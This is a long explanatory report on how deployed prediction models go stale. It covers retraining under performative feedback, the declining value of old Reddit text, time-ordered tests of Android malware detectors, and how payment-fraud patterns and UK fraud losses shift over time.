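Plain retraining fails when the response to the forecast is strong, but other methods can work. In the last column of the table, the museum moves its forecast only halfway towards the latest result each time, and its fourth forecast is almost exactly right. Fybish and Susnjak describe a similar method, which slows retraining to prevent large jumps. The museum could also calculate the response. Forecasts of 0 and 10 led to attendances of 10 and −2, which is enough to work out that e is −1.2 and that the correct forecast is 4.55. Updating a model more aggressively therefore does not always improve it, because the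 updates may be causing the drift.

Adjusting the forecast in smaller steps does not help when people's response reinforces it. If people like crowds and e is 1.2, the forecasts go 0, 10, 22, 36.4 and keep rising, and smaller steps only slow the rise.

### When the response map changes

The theory assumes that the distribution map stays fixed, so that deploying the same model in two different years would produce the same data. Suppose instead that the museum is becoming more popular, and the 10 in its formula rises by 1 every week. If nobody responded to the forecasts, each one would be 1 unit too low. The response multiplies this error from outside drift by 1/(1 − e), so the forecasts end up 0.67 too low if people avoid crowds (e = −0.5) and 2 too low if they follow crowds (e = 0.5). In both cases the museum has to keep retraining.

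The assumption that deploying the same model always produces the same behaviour is least plausible for inventive opponents. Perdomo and colleagues list fraud detection as a performative setting, and the assumption might hold for criminals who choose among methods they already know. But once criminals had worked out how to talk cardholders out of their passcodes, a bank could deploy the same model and get different frauds. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that their framework leaves out a related process, which the philosopher Ian Hacking called the looping effect, in which classifying people creates new social categories and alters existing ones. A bank might reach a stable model for this year's scams and have to start again when criminals invent a new one. How often that happens depends on the criminals' ingenuity, which the convergence condition does not measure.

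For retraining to settle, similar models also have to lead to similar behaviour. Suppose an outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half, and 0 otherwise. Retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable prediction exists. Sharp jumps like this appear in models of strategic classification, where perfectly rational applicants know the exact rule and change just enough to pass. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner think real populations often respond less abruptly, and they describe a version of these models with noisier responses and more robust results. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) assumes that behaviour changes continuously with the predictions, but nothing else about the response. It proves limits on error when predictions change the behaviour of people in the training sample, the wider population, or both.

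Competitors can disturb the process too. If several banks serve the same customers, each one retrains on data that the others' models have helped change. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), reports that retraining by several organisations can converge under some conditions and become chaotic under others.

### When people respond slowly

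The basic theory also assumes that people have finished responding to a model before the organisation retrains it. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that traffic may settle within hours of new route recommendations, while loan applicants may need years to learn how to respond to a new scoring model.

Researchers have extended the theory by letting each round's data depend on the previous round's data as well as on the model. Retraining still converges if both influences are weak enough. In one simple version, some people respond to the new model in each round and the rest carry on as before. If half of the museum's visitors respond each week and e is −1.2, the forecasts run 0, 10, 4, 4.6, 4.54 and settle, so the visitors' slow response has the same effect as the museum's caution.

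When the response is weak, however, its slowness only makes the adjustment take longer. If e is −0.5 and only a tenth of visitors respond each week, removing 99 per cent of the initial error takes 26 rounds instead of seven.

An organisation that could simulate people's responses accurately could find the eventual stable model without waiting for real data. But if it deployed that model immediately, the model would fit badly until people had adjusted, so it might need a series of intermediate models. An organisation without such a simulation has to wait for people to respond, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution when that takes impractically long. Estimating the eventual response from early changes is a partial remedy, but it requires a good mathematical description of the data and observations from many deployments.

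Waiting to see how borrowers respond limits how quickly a lender can retrain its model, even if the lender has to go through the process only once. If each round of lending takes three years to show its full effect, seven rounds of retraining take 21 years. Faster computers would not shorten that unless they could also simulate borrowers reliably.

### Evidence from outside simulations

Most experiments on performative prediction use simulated responses. Perdomo and colleagues took the real records of 18,357 people in a credit-scoring dataset and used a formula to simulate how applicants would adjust three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to get a better score. Retraining converged within a few rounds when they assumed a weak response and diverged when they assumed a strong one. A variant that makes one small correction per round also converged under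 weak responses, although none of the responses they tried met the theoretical condition for convergence. The conditions may therefore be stricter than many systems need.

Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded a real distribution map. Recording one would mean deploying many models on real people and tracking what followed each one. That would be expensive and sometimes unethical, and the results would cover only the models tried. Fybish and Susnjak call for more real-world comparisons, because researchers have demonstrated many proposed methods on theoretical models or synthetic data. Nobody yet knows what share of real systems would stabilise under retraining.

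There is better evidence for the more basic claim that predictions affect behaviour. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) cites research showing that price estimates from the property company Zillow influence sale prices, and that lenders' judgements of borrowers change the borrowers' finances through the interest rates they pay.

Web search provides one of the few measurements of how strongly a model can affect behaviour. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe online experiments in which consistently moving the top search result down changed its traffic by as much as 66 per cent. They estimate that Google could influence about 30 per cent of the traffic to a price-comparison site, under assumptions about how many visitors Google sends there and how often the site ranks near the top. These figures show that a ranking system can have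 a large effect on what people do, but not whether the model would stabilise under repeated retraining, which depends on how behaviour changes from one version to the next.

The effect also depends on how many people a model reaches. Suppose the museum's e is −1.2 when every visitor reads the forecast, and shrinks towards zero in proportion as fewer do. If 40 per cent read it, e is −0.48 and retraining settles, but if more than 83 per cent read it, retraining fails. An organisation could therefore run a successful pilot and find that its experience no longer applies after a full launch, even if nothing else has changed.

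A company often cannot tell from ordinary business records how strongly its predictions affect people's behaviour. Suppose a lender charges a higher interest rate to everyone it considers risky, and many of them default. Their circumstances or the higher rate may have caused the defaults, and the records contain no similar borrowers who were charged a lower rate. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that the two causes generally cannot be separated using such records when the borrower's features completely determine the prediction. A lender that has kept its predictions on file can sometimes separate them if the predictions included some randomness, or if the model was more complex than the true relation between features and outcomes. Sorting people into a few risk bands can also help, because the lender will have treated nearly identical borrowers on either side of a boundary differently.

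Ignoring how behaviour responds to predictions matters most when a new model's predictions differ greatly from the old one's. In a simple case that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues analyse, the extra error grows with the square of the response's strength and the square of that difference in predictions. Halving the difference would cut the extra error to a quarter.

*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a more direct test by assigning predictions at random and comparing the outcomes. It assumes for simplicity that the effect is the same for everyone. By a standard statistical calculation, a lender would need about 3,800 borrowers in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in defaults from 10 to 12 per cent, and about 14,700 in each to detect a rise from 10 to 11 per cent. The lender would have to charge some borrowers a higher rate at random, then wait for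 the loans to end.

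## Tests that train on old data and score on new data

Researchers can measure how fast a frozen model becomes outdated using only an archive of dated cases. They train the model on cases from before a cut-off date and score it on cases from each later month or year. Unlike studies of how people respond to a model, these tests don't require trials on real people.

Many published tests instead use a random split, which means shuffling the archive, training the model on most of it and scoring it on the rest. This works well if nothing changes over time, but otherwise the model benefits from training on data newer than some of the test data. Suppose a new malware family (a group of closely related malicious programs) appears in 2016. Shuffling puts some of its variants in the training set and near-copies of them in the test set, so the model easily recognises the copies, even though a security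 company in 2015 could not have trained on any of them.

### What an old dataset is worth

A drop in accuracy on one task is hard to compare with a drop on another. Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022), in *Time and the Value of Data*, got round this by converting the drop into an amount of data:

1. Train a model on the old dataset and measure its error on current cases.
2. Train the same kind of model on current datasets of several sizes and measure those errors too.
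3. Find the size of current dataset that gives the same error as the old one.

They call the result the old dataset's equivalent size.

They also proved that if the distribution has changed, even an infinite amount of old data is only as useful as a finite amount of current data. Suppose a model has to estimate how often one word follows another, and the true figure has risen from 50 to 52 per cent. Unlimited old text gives an estimate of exactly 50 per cent, which is 2 points too low. An estimate from about 625 current examples is typically wrong by 2 points as well, because of chance, so no amount of old text is worth more than about 625 current examples. If the true figure had risen to 60 per cent, the limit would be about 24.

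In the same case, a hundred old examples are worth about 86 current ones, because chance causes most of the error in such a small sample whatever its age. Ten thousand equally old examples are worth only about 590 current ones, or 6 per cent of their original value. Valavi and colleagues proved a general version of this result under some simplifying assumptions, and it agrees with the window calculation for the bank. A company should therefore retrain more often as it collects data faster.

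The researchers measured the loss in practice with posts and comments from the discussion site Reddit, written between 2006 and 2018. They divided the text into periods, most of them one month long, and trained models to predict the next word. The models were a small variant of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with 44.9 million parameters. They trained models on samples of 1.25 million to 40 million words from each period, then tested every model on every other period. After about seven years, 100 megabytes of text was worth as much for training as 50 megabytes of current text. In the detailed results, the half-life was seven to eight years.

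Current language models are far larger and learn from far more text. The equivalent size depends on the learning method as well as the data, so the figure may differ for these models. Their larger datasets would tend to make it shorter.

Text can also lose half its value while the model's predictions get only slightly worse. The experiment scored predictions with a penalty that rises as the model gives the actual next word a lower probability. When the penalty was about 4, a change of 0.1 altered the equivalent size by roughly 50 MB, so a rise of only 2 or 3 per cent can mean that the text has lost half its value. This sensitivity also makes the estimates noisy. In one month, some datasets were estimated to be worth more than their actual size.

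### Half-lives by subject

Reddit covers subjects that change at very different speeds. In *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2021) repeated the measurement for separate forums, again with 100 MB of text, and fitted an exponential decline to each.

| Reddit forum | Half-life of the text |
|---|---|
| History | over 100 years |
| Relationships | 67 years |
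| Technology | 12.8 years |
| All of Reddit | 8.2 years |
| American football (NFL) | 6.9 years |
| Politics | 4.6 years |
| Basketball (NBA) | 3.7 years |
| World news | 3.0 years |
| Hockey | 2.8 years |

The archive covers only about 12 years, so the longest half-lives are extrapolations. They indicate that the text lost almost no value in that time, but its usefulness next century is unknown.

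The shorter half-lives are averages that can hide sudden changes. Political text from October 2012 lost most of its value for training around the start of 2015, and was least useful in February 2016, as the American presidential primaries began. Someone who had planned for a smooth decline with a half-life of 4.6 years would have retrained their model too late. The value of hockey text rose and fell with the seasons, so some of the loss that looked permanent was temporary.

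Valavi and colleagues suggest that basketball text ages faster than American football text because each team played 82 games a season instead of 16, which gave people more new events to discuss. Yet baseball text has a half-life of 5.7 years, even though baseball teams play 162 games. The researchers propose that baseball players have longer careers, so the same names stay in use. This is plausible, but they came up with the explanation after seeing the results and did not test it separately.

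According to Valavi and colleagues, a 2017 study by Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker found little evidence that keeping old search logs improves search results. The old logs may have been stale, or the search engines may already have had so much data that more of any age would have made little difference. Valavi and colleagues favour staleness, on the grounds that companies with enormous datasets still collect new data aggressively. Both explanations lead to the same decision about how long to keep logs, but the value of new data would be high if staleness is the reason and low if the company already has enough data.

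### Rules for a fair test of malware detectors

Malware developers have an incentive to make their programs look harmless. Android malware suits tests that split data by date because AndroZoo, a public archive, holds millions of dated apps. Researchers usually count an app as malicious if at least four antivirus engines flag it and as harmless if none does, and they discard apps flagged by one to three.

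Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set three rules for testing detectors on such an archive:

- Every app in the training set must be older than every app in the test set.
- The malicious and harmless apps in each test period must come from the same dates. Otherwise a model can separate them by age, for example by checking whether an app uses a recently added Android function.
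- The test set must contain a realistic share of malware, which they put at about 10 per cent for Android.

The third rule matters because the usual score for detectors, F1, depends on the share of apps that are malicious. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious apps that the detector flags), and a perfect detector scores 1. Suppose a detector catches 70 per cent of malware and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless apps. Its F1 is 0.65 if a tenth of the apps are malicious, but 0.82 if nine tenths are, because there are fewer harmless apps to flag by mistake.

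The rules greatly lowered the scores of two well-known detectors. Drebin, which looks at features such as an app's permissions and function calls, scored 0.91 on a random split of 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. It averaged 0.58 when Pendlebury and colleagues trained it on the 2014 apps and tested it on those from the next two years. MaMaDroid, which analyses how an app's functions call one another, fell from 0.83 to 0.32. Its developers had reported scores of up to 0.99, using a test set that was 86 per cent malware. MaMaDroid had the best published scores of the three detectors in the study but did worst in the time-ordered test.

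Drift caused only part of these gaps. The randomly split models could also learn from three years of apps instead of one. MaMaDroid's time-ordered score rose from 0.32 to 0.53 when the researchers removed harmless apps from its training set until half of the remaining apps were malware. That change added no newer data, so a good part of the poor result came from how they had trained the detector.

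### How far detectors decline over a decade

Later studies followed frozen detectors for longer. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the 2018 study, used 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. Drebin, trained on apps from 2014, averaged 0.72 in the first year after training, 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in both the third and the fourth. Even in the first three months it averaged only 0.75, compared with 0.85 on a random split. In the 2018 study, a neural network that used the same features had seemed to decline more slowly than Drebin. Over four years that advantage disappeared, with the two averaging 0.49 and 0.50.

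For *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) assembled just over a million apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015 because the archive had no usable entries for that year. Only ten of the 1,380 malware families appear in every year to 2024. The researchers trained several detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014. The one that did best on apps from that period used LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees. It missed 1.7 per cent of malware from the training years, 51 per cent from 2016 and 2017, and 64 per cent from 2018 onwards, but it wrongly flagged fewer than 3 per cent of harmless apps throughout.

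In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on apps from 2013 alone and tested 858,859 apps in three ways: by each app's code and declared permissions, by its behaviour when run in a controlled environment, and by the network of calls between its functions. The table shows F1 scores for frozen detectors in the three studies; the *McNdroid* row uses only code and permissions.

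| Test | Trained on | Starting score | Next test period | Last test period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kan and colleagues, Drebin | 2014 | 0.85 (random split) | 0.72 (2015) | 0.39 (2018) |
| Haque and colleagues, LightGBM | 2013–2014 | 0.97 (held-out months of 2013–2014) | 0.59 (2016–2017) | 0.47 (2018–2025) |
| Kamol and colleagues, LightGBM | 2013 | 0.92 (2014) | 0.40 (2016–2017) | 0.36 (2018–2025) |

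These figures are not half-lives. To calculate half-lives, the researchers would have had to train more detectors on different amounts of current data and find which amount matched the old data's score. A percentage fall in F1 also means much more practical harm than the same percentage fall in a dataset's value.

The decline was also uneven. The LAMDA detectors did worse in 2017 and 2018 than in the four years that followed, then dropped sharply again in 2024. Some of the 2024 drop may come from the mix of apps in the data, which includes 41,648 malicious apps from 2022 but only 794 from 2024 and 23 from 2025. F1 tends to fall when malware is rare, even if the detector is just as good at telling malicious apps from benign ones. The third TESSERACT rule is meant to prevent this problem. The share of malware missed is a better measure here because it does not depend on the mix, although a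 2025 figure based on 23 apps means little.

The results also depend on the dataset. On an older dataset, API Graph, the same LightGBM method fell from 0.86 to 0.67 after a year, then stayed near 0.68 for the next four years. Kan and colleagues found weaker drift in Windows malware and malicious PDF files than in Android malware. Attackers write those too, so the presence of attackers alone probably does not explain why Android detectors aged so fast.

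Another possible reason is that harmless apps changed even more than malicious ones, which Kamol and colleagues found by comparing the calls between functions. This was probably because Android and the tools for building apps kept changing. If so, much of the drift in this supposedly adversarial field would have happened without any adversary.

### Updating the detectors

Since the archive contains later apps with labels, researchers can also test a detector while updating it over time. Pendlebury and colleagues first retrained Drebin every month on every new app. This took 71,988 labels over two years and raised its average F1 from 0.58 to 0.82. They then tried active learning, labelling only the apps that the model classified with least confidence. Labelling 1 per cent of the apps (709) raised the average F1 to 0.71, more than half the gain from labelling every app. Labelling 5 per cent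 achieved 85 per cent of that gain.

By one cited estimate, an average company can label about 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, labelling 709 apps takes nine days' work spread over two years, while labelling every app would take 900 days. Drebin needed a continuing supply of fresh examples, but a small, well-chosen set prevented most of its loss in performance.

Setting doubtful apps aside for later inspection raised Drebin's score to 0.72 but left 10,283 apps for someone to check. It lowered MaMaDroid's score from 0.32 to 0.28.

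Updating was less successful over a longer period. Kamol and colleagues compared two methods with a budget of 400 labels a month. One, by Yizheng Chen and colleagues, uses active learning and retrains every month. With features from code and permissions, it scored 0.96 in 2014, 0.87 in 2016 and 2017, and 0.71 from 2018 onwards. The other, CADE, looks for apps that lie unusually far from known groups. It scored 0.92, 0.52 and 0.21 in the same periods, so in the last one it did worse than the LightGBM detector that nobody had updated. Haque and colleagues also found that CADE scored 0.89 on the older API Graph collection but 0.44 on LAMDA, so a method that copes with mild drift may fail when the drift is stronger.

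Combining all three kinds of feature helped some frozen detectors without any new labels. In the McNdroid tests, it raised LightGBM's score for 2018 onwards from 0.36 to 0.48, but did not improve its score for 2016 and 2017. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because Kamol and colleagues report whichever way of combining the features did best in each period, and someone choosing in 2013 would not have known which one that was.

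Tests on historical data also make labels available sooner than they would be in practice. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their dataset in 2016 partly because earlier research had found that antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle. When they retrained the detector each month, they gave it the settled verdicts immediately. A company that relied on other firms' antivirus engines would have had to use provisional verdicts or wait, and one that labelled apps by hand could have labelled only as many as its analysts had time for.

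### Attackers who were not attacking this model

The people who wrote the malware in these archives were trying to get past the antivirus products and app-store checks of their day, not the detectors under test. Some of their tricks work against many detectors. The Android malware SoumniBot, for example, disguises the file that lists an app's permissions and components, where Drebin gets many of its features. Other tricks would have been aimed at one product's weaknesses and would not cause errors in a different model.

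A detector in real use might lose accuracy faster than a frozen copy in a laboratory, because attackers could test new programs against it until one got through. This would matter most for a widely used detector, since attackers would gain more by evading it. Tests that train fraud and hate-speech models on old data and score them on new data may likewise understate how quickly those models go stale in use.

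The labels also miss some successful attacks. If a malicious app evaded every antivirus engine, the researchers would have labelled it harmless and scored a detector that passed it as correct. That label can change if the engines later detect the app, and labels can also change from malware to harmless. When Haque and colleagues rechecked their collection, about 5 per cent of the 2017 apps they had labelled as malware were no longer flagged by any engine.

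## What payment records show about fraudsters' adaptation

Unlike the people who wrote that archived malware, fraudsters adapt to the very models whose results the bank is recording. But the bank's decisions affect which frauds it discovers and when, so its records are harder to learn from than a malware archive.

### Why feedback on fraud is slow and incomplete

A bank's quickest labels come from investigators, who check payments that the model has flagged. Most frauds the model misses come to light later, when customers complain. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes a system that trains one model on investigators' findings and another on customers' complaints. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) also uses a separate model for each kind of label, and takes a weighted combination of their scores. Because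 investigators check only flagged payments, the bank usually learns about a new type of fraud that the model doesn't recognise from complaints, so the labels it needs most tend to arrive last.

The length of the delay depends on what counts as a label. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured how long a real system took to block a card after the first fraud on it. The system blocked 1 per cent of the cards within an hour, 30 per cent within a day and a large majority within ten days. In *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* (2025), Sethi, Gupta and colleagues at Mastercard put the wait for confirmation of fraud at one to six months. By the earlier calculation, the maximum error that a delay can cause is 18 times as large at six months as at ten days.

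Some fraudulent payments are never labeled as fraud. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that companies have too few investigators to check every alert, and that some customers rarely read their card statements. Unnoticed frauds stay in the records as honest payments, so the next model learns to approve similar frauds.

A bank rarely learns whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent, so it can also misjudge its accuracy. Suppose it blocks 100 payments, 60 of them fraudulent, and approves 40 other fraudulent payments that customers later report. It has stopped 60 per cent of the fraud, but if it assumes every blocked payment was fraudulent, it will think it stopped 100 out of 140, or 71 per cent.

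*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this problem from ordinary delay. If the delay is unrelated to the model's decisions and to whether a payment is fraudulent, a bank's estimate of the model's accuracy is only out of date. If the model's decisions determine which labels the bank sees, the estimate is biased, and waiting longer does not correct it. A bank can reduce the bias by finding out which payments in a random sample are fraudulent, including some it would normally block. This takes investigators' time or, if the bank lets the payments through, means accepting some fraud.

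Sethi and colleagues call the wait for labels a "blind period" because a model can deteriorate during it without anyone noticing. Until the labels arrive, a company can detect drift only if the payments start to look different. When criminals talk cardholders out of their passcodes, the thefts may look much like purchases the bank has always approved.

A system called PRODEM trains a second model to predict when a bank's fraud model will be wrong, concentrating on payments from after the fraud model's training period. If the second model predicts more errors than usual among today's unlabelled payments, the bank has an early warning. On two datasets from a payment network, PRODEM detected deterioration better than statistical drift tests, and before the true labels were available. But the second model also learns from past mistakes, so a sufficiently new scam might get past both models. A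 warning also doesn't show which payments were fraudulent, and the bank needs to know that to retrain the fraud model.

### Five months on a Chinese payment platform

In *Online Fraud Detection via Test-Time Retrieval-Based Representation Enrichment* (2025), Qiao, Wang and colleagues trained fraud models on about 1.9 million transactions made on a Chinese mobile payment platform in September 2022, then froze the models and tested them on each of the next five months. The models used only a record of which buttons the customer had pressed in the app during the previous 24 hours, with no details of the payment itself.

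The researchers scored the models by AUC, which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen fraud as riskier than a randomly chosen honest payment. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Unlike F1, AUC does not depend on how common fraud is. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, scored 0.831 in October and 0.799 in February. It therefore rated the honest payment as riskier than the fraud in about 17 per cent of pairs in October and 20 per cent in February.

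Scores dropped sharply in January, the month of the Chinese New Year, then partly recovered in February. Nobody had updated the models, so the recovery must have come from a change in the payments. Some of the lost value was seasonal, as with the text from hockey forums, so a bank that threw away last year's holiday records would have to learn the same patterns again.

Qiao and colleagues attribute the general decline to new fraud tactics and the January drop to scammers exploiting a time when people spend more and are less careful. Their data can't confirm either explanation, because honest customers also behave differently during a holiday. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019), which studied Belgian card payments, lists changes in both shoppers' habits and criminals' techniques as sources of drift. On the Chinese platform, an app update that moved some buttons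 could also have lowered the scores.

Qiao and colleagues then tried to recover the lost accuracy without any new labels. For each payment, their method does the following:

1. It turns the customer's button presses into a list of numbers, so that similar behaviour gives similar lists.
2. It searches recent payments for the most similar lists.
3. It combines these, giving the closest ones the most weight, and adds the result to the payment's own list.
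4. It calculates a fraud score, using a component that has learned how many neighbours to take into account.

The method raised the transformer's February score from 0.799 to 0.823, which recovered about three quarters of the loss since October. The five types of model tested gained between 0.005 and 0.024. When the method searched the September training data instead, the transformer reached only 0.803, so most of its improvement came from data on recent behaviour.

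A bank can therefore get some of the benefit of fresh experience before it knows which payments were fraudulent. The experiment probably overstates this benefit, because the method searched all the test data, including payments made after the one it was scoring. A live system would have only the earlier payments. Qiao and colleagues also dismissed regular retraining as too expensive without testing it, so a model retrained each month might have done even better.

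### More card frauds, smaller losses

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* covers a much longer period and most of the country's large banks, although it counts losses rather than model errors. It divides payment fraud into unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal makes the payment without the account holder's permission, and authorised fraud, in which a criminal tricks the account holder into making it.

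| | 2020 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised losses | £783.8m | £703.4m | −10% |
| Unauthorised cases | 2.91m | 3.81m | +31% |
| Authorised losses | £420.7m | £576.4m | +37% |
| Authorised cases | 154,614 | 248,070 | +60% |

Cards account for 99 per cent of unauthorised cases. The average loss per card fraud fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025. The number of cases roughly doubled between 2016 and 2025, but total card losses fell from £618 million to £595 million. UK Finance credits passcodes and other identity checks with reducing the average loss, even though criminals often get round them. In remote purchase fraud, the average loss fell in every year but one after 2016, which suggests that no single measure was responsible.

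Some criminals now also advertise discounted goods through fake social media profiles. When a shopper orders something, the criminal buys it from a genuine retailer with someone else's card details and keeps the shopper's money. The retailer receives an order for an ordinary product that an ordinary customer wants, so there are few signs of fraud for a model to detect.

Two ratios suggest that card defences improved despite this. Between 2016 and 2025, losses fell from 8.4p to 5.7p per £100 spent, and the share of attempted card fraud that banks prevented rose from 61 to 69 per cent by value. Had banks prevented only 61 per cent in 2025, that year's attempts would have cost about £743 million instead of £595 million. The prevention figures are less reliable than the loss figures, because any honest payments that banks counted as prevented fraud would inflate the share.

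The rise in case numbers has since reversed. According to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), unauthorised cases in the first half of 2026 were 17 per cent lower than a year before, but losses fell by only 2 per cent, so the average loss per case rose from about £177 to £209. Banks prevented £810.5 million of unauthorised fraud, down from the £870 million that UK Finance (2025) reported for the first half of 2025. Since both prevented and successful fraud fell, criminals seem to have attempted less unauthorised fraud. Losses from authorised fraud rose by 22 per cent to £316 million.

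But over the same six months, organisations filed more than 220,000 cases with the National Fraud Database, a record for the first half of a year (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High*). The fraud prevention body Cifas attributed the increase to account takeovers and identity fraud. Unlike this database, UK Finance counts only payment frauds that caused a loss, so both trends can be correct.

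### When one route closes

Chip cards had earlier displaced fraud from Britain to other countries. Criminals used to make counterfeit cards by copying the data from a card's magnetic stripe. After Britain introduced chips, criminals used their counterfeits in countries that still accepted the stripe, but the number of such countries shrank as more of them adopted chips. UK Finance attributes the fall in counterfeit card fraud since 2008 to the introduction of chips in Britain and their later spread abroad.

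Chips also offered no protection when a criminal typed stolen card details into a website. By 2016, remote purchases made up 70 per cent of card fraud losses, and counterfeits only 6 per cent. This is consistent with chips pushing fraud online, but online shopping was also growing and would have attracted criminals anyway. UK Finance's current tables start after most of the shift. Losses from counterfeits and remote purchases have both fallen since 2016, so the tables do not show one replacing the other.

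The fall in counterfeiting has lasted, with losses dropping from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025, and banks did not have to keep collecting examples of new counterfeits. Replacing the cards and terminals was expensive, but closer to a one-time cost than retraining a model is. The replacement solved the problem of copied stripes, but banks kept paying to fight other kinds of fraud.

A more recent shift took place within authorised fraud. In a redirection scam, the victim means to pay someone genuine but sends the money to a criminal's account. A house buyer, for example, might receive a message that appears to come from a solicitor and gives new bank details for the deposit. In a fake-payee scam, the victim pays exactly the person they meant to pay, who turns out to be running a false shop, investment or romance. Adding up UK Finance's figures for the four types of scam in each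 group gives these totals:

| Year | Losses to redirection scams | Losses to fake-payee scams |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £220.3m | £200.5m |
| 2021 | £284.2m | £298.8m |
| 2022 | £240.5m | £244.6m |
| 2023 | £198.1m | £261.5m |
| 2024 | £160.1m | £323.9m |
| 2025 | £139.3m | £437.2m |

Banks have better tools against redirection than against fake payees. They can check whether the name the customer entered matches the account, and warn about common tricks before the money leaves. But a fake payee may pass the name check, and a customer who trusts the payee is likely to ignore the warning. Scams with fake payees also tend to begin with small payments that look normal. The average romance scam involved 9.7 payments in 2025, so by the time the amounts become unusual, the recipient may look like an established contact.

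Between 2021 and 2025, redirection losses fell by £145 million and fake-payee losses rose by £138 million. Criminals moving from one to the other would explain the similar totals, but it fits the years in between less well. Both kinds of loss fell in 2022. From 2023 to 2025, fake-payee losses grew by three times as much as redirection losses fell, so at least some of that growth probably had another source.

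The timing of the frauds is also uncertain. UK Finance records a loss when someone confirms the fraud, and victims of investment and romance scams may take years to realise they were defrauded. Many of the cases recorded in 2025 probably began earlier, so a bank that trained a model on them would be training it partly on tactics from several years before.

Some fraud may also have shifted to payments that the published figures don't cover. Cavaglieri reports in *Watch out for the 'hybrid' payment scam that banks refuse to refund* that criminals who used to ask for bank transfers increasingly persuade victims to approve card payments. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, received 3,653 complaints about authorised card payments in 2025 at the firms Cavaglieri examined. It said in June 2026 that complaints about scams that mix payment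 types were still increasing. UK Finance does not yet publish losses from authorised card scams, so a bank could report less transfer fraud even if its customers were losing the same money through card payments.

Jonathan Frost of BioCatch, which sells fraud detection technology, told Cavaglieri that fraud is "like a balloon – squeeze it and it expands somewhere else". The counterfeit figures are a reason to doubt that suppressing one kind of fraud always produces an equal amount of another. Criminals who have to switch from copying cards to gaining a stranger's trust over several months need different skills, and some may give up or earn less.

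### Better defences, displaced criminals or more payments

UK Finance's totals fit two explanations. Banks may have held losses roughly level through constant effort while criminals attacked more often, or criminals may have moved from payments that models could classify to payments that offered models little useful data. The evidence for the first explanation is strongest for cards, where losses fell as a share of spending and banks stopped more of the attempted fraud. The second fits authorised fraud better, because losses grew most where the customer's own behaviour makes a payment look legitimate.

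Lunghi (2025) offers one reason criminals might prefer a new method to fooling a model directly. The thesis, which drew on real industrial data, found that standard attacks on machine-learning models work poorly against card fraud systems, partly because thieves know little about the cards they steal and so struggle to imitate the owners' normal spending. Lunghi also designed an attack that makes up for this lack of knowledge through trial and error, so it may not protect these systems for long.

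More payments also create more opportunities for fraud, regardless of how criminals respond to defences. The ratio of losses to spending implies that card spending grew by about two fifths between 2016 and 2025. Losses through internet banking fell from £159.7 million in 2020 to £52.6 million in 2025, while losses through mobile banking doubled to £43.9 million. Customers were moving to mobile banking too, and UK Finance says the pattern largely follows use, so the shift need not mean that defences displaced fraud from one channel to the other. Open Banking (2026), whose system lets other companies start payments from a customer's bank account, similarly reports that firms see fraud growing broadly in line with payments.

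Reimbursement rules also make the authorised figures harder to interpret. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most victims who send up to £85,000 to another UK account through the main transfer systems. Victims now have more reason to report scams they might once have kept quiet about, which could raise the recorded total even if fraud did not increase. Banks also have more reason to stop scams. Banks and other payment firms returned 61 per cent of all authorised losses to victims in 2025, up from 42 per cent in 2020.

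The rules do not cover international transfers or transfers within the same bank, and Which? (2026), a consumer group, drew attention to the sharp rise in scams that use them. Losses through international transfers grew by 40 per cent in 2025, twice as fast as losses through Faster Payments, the main British system for instant transfers. Better reporting is unlikely to explain the difference, since the rules gave victims of international scams no right to a refund. Criminals may have found that banks checked these transfers less carefully. International losses are still much smaller, at £69.6 million compared with £460.9 million through Faster Payments.

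The trend also depends on the starting year. Authorised losses rose by 37 per cent from 2020 to 2025, but they were slightly higher in 2021 than in 2025. The totals are not adjusted for inflation, so losses that stayed level in pounds fell in real terms. The evidence of displacement would be stronger if some banks introduced a defence before others and scams then moved to customers of the slower banks, because general growth in fraud could not explain that shift.

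UK Finance also has an interest in how people read its figures. Its members pay most of the refunds, and its case that technology and telecoms companies should contribute is stronger if banks appear to be doing well against fraud that begins elsewhere. It reports that 66 per cent of authorised cases start online and another 17 per cent through telecoms, but these shares rely on victims' own accounts, which UK Finance does not check case by case. Online cases make up only 32 per cent of the losses, because they include many small purchase scams. Which? has often opposed the banks over refunds and once urged the regulator not to give in to industry pressure to weaken them. It too blames technology companies for letting fraudsters use their platforms.

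If scams begin outside the payment system, retraining on more recent payments can give a bank only limited help, because the useful evidence is in an advert or conversation that the bank never sees. UK Finance says that when it shared intelligence with a major online platform in a trial, the platform detected 30 per cent more fraudulent adverts. UK Finance does not say how many adverts the trial covered or whether fewer customers lost money.

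## How evasion of automated content moderation evolves

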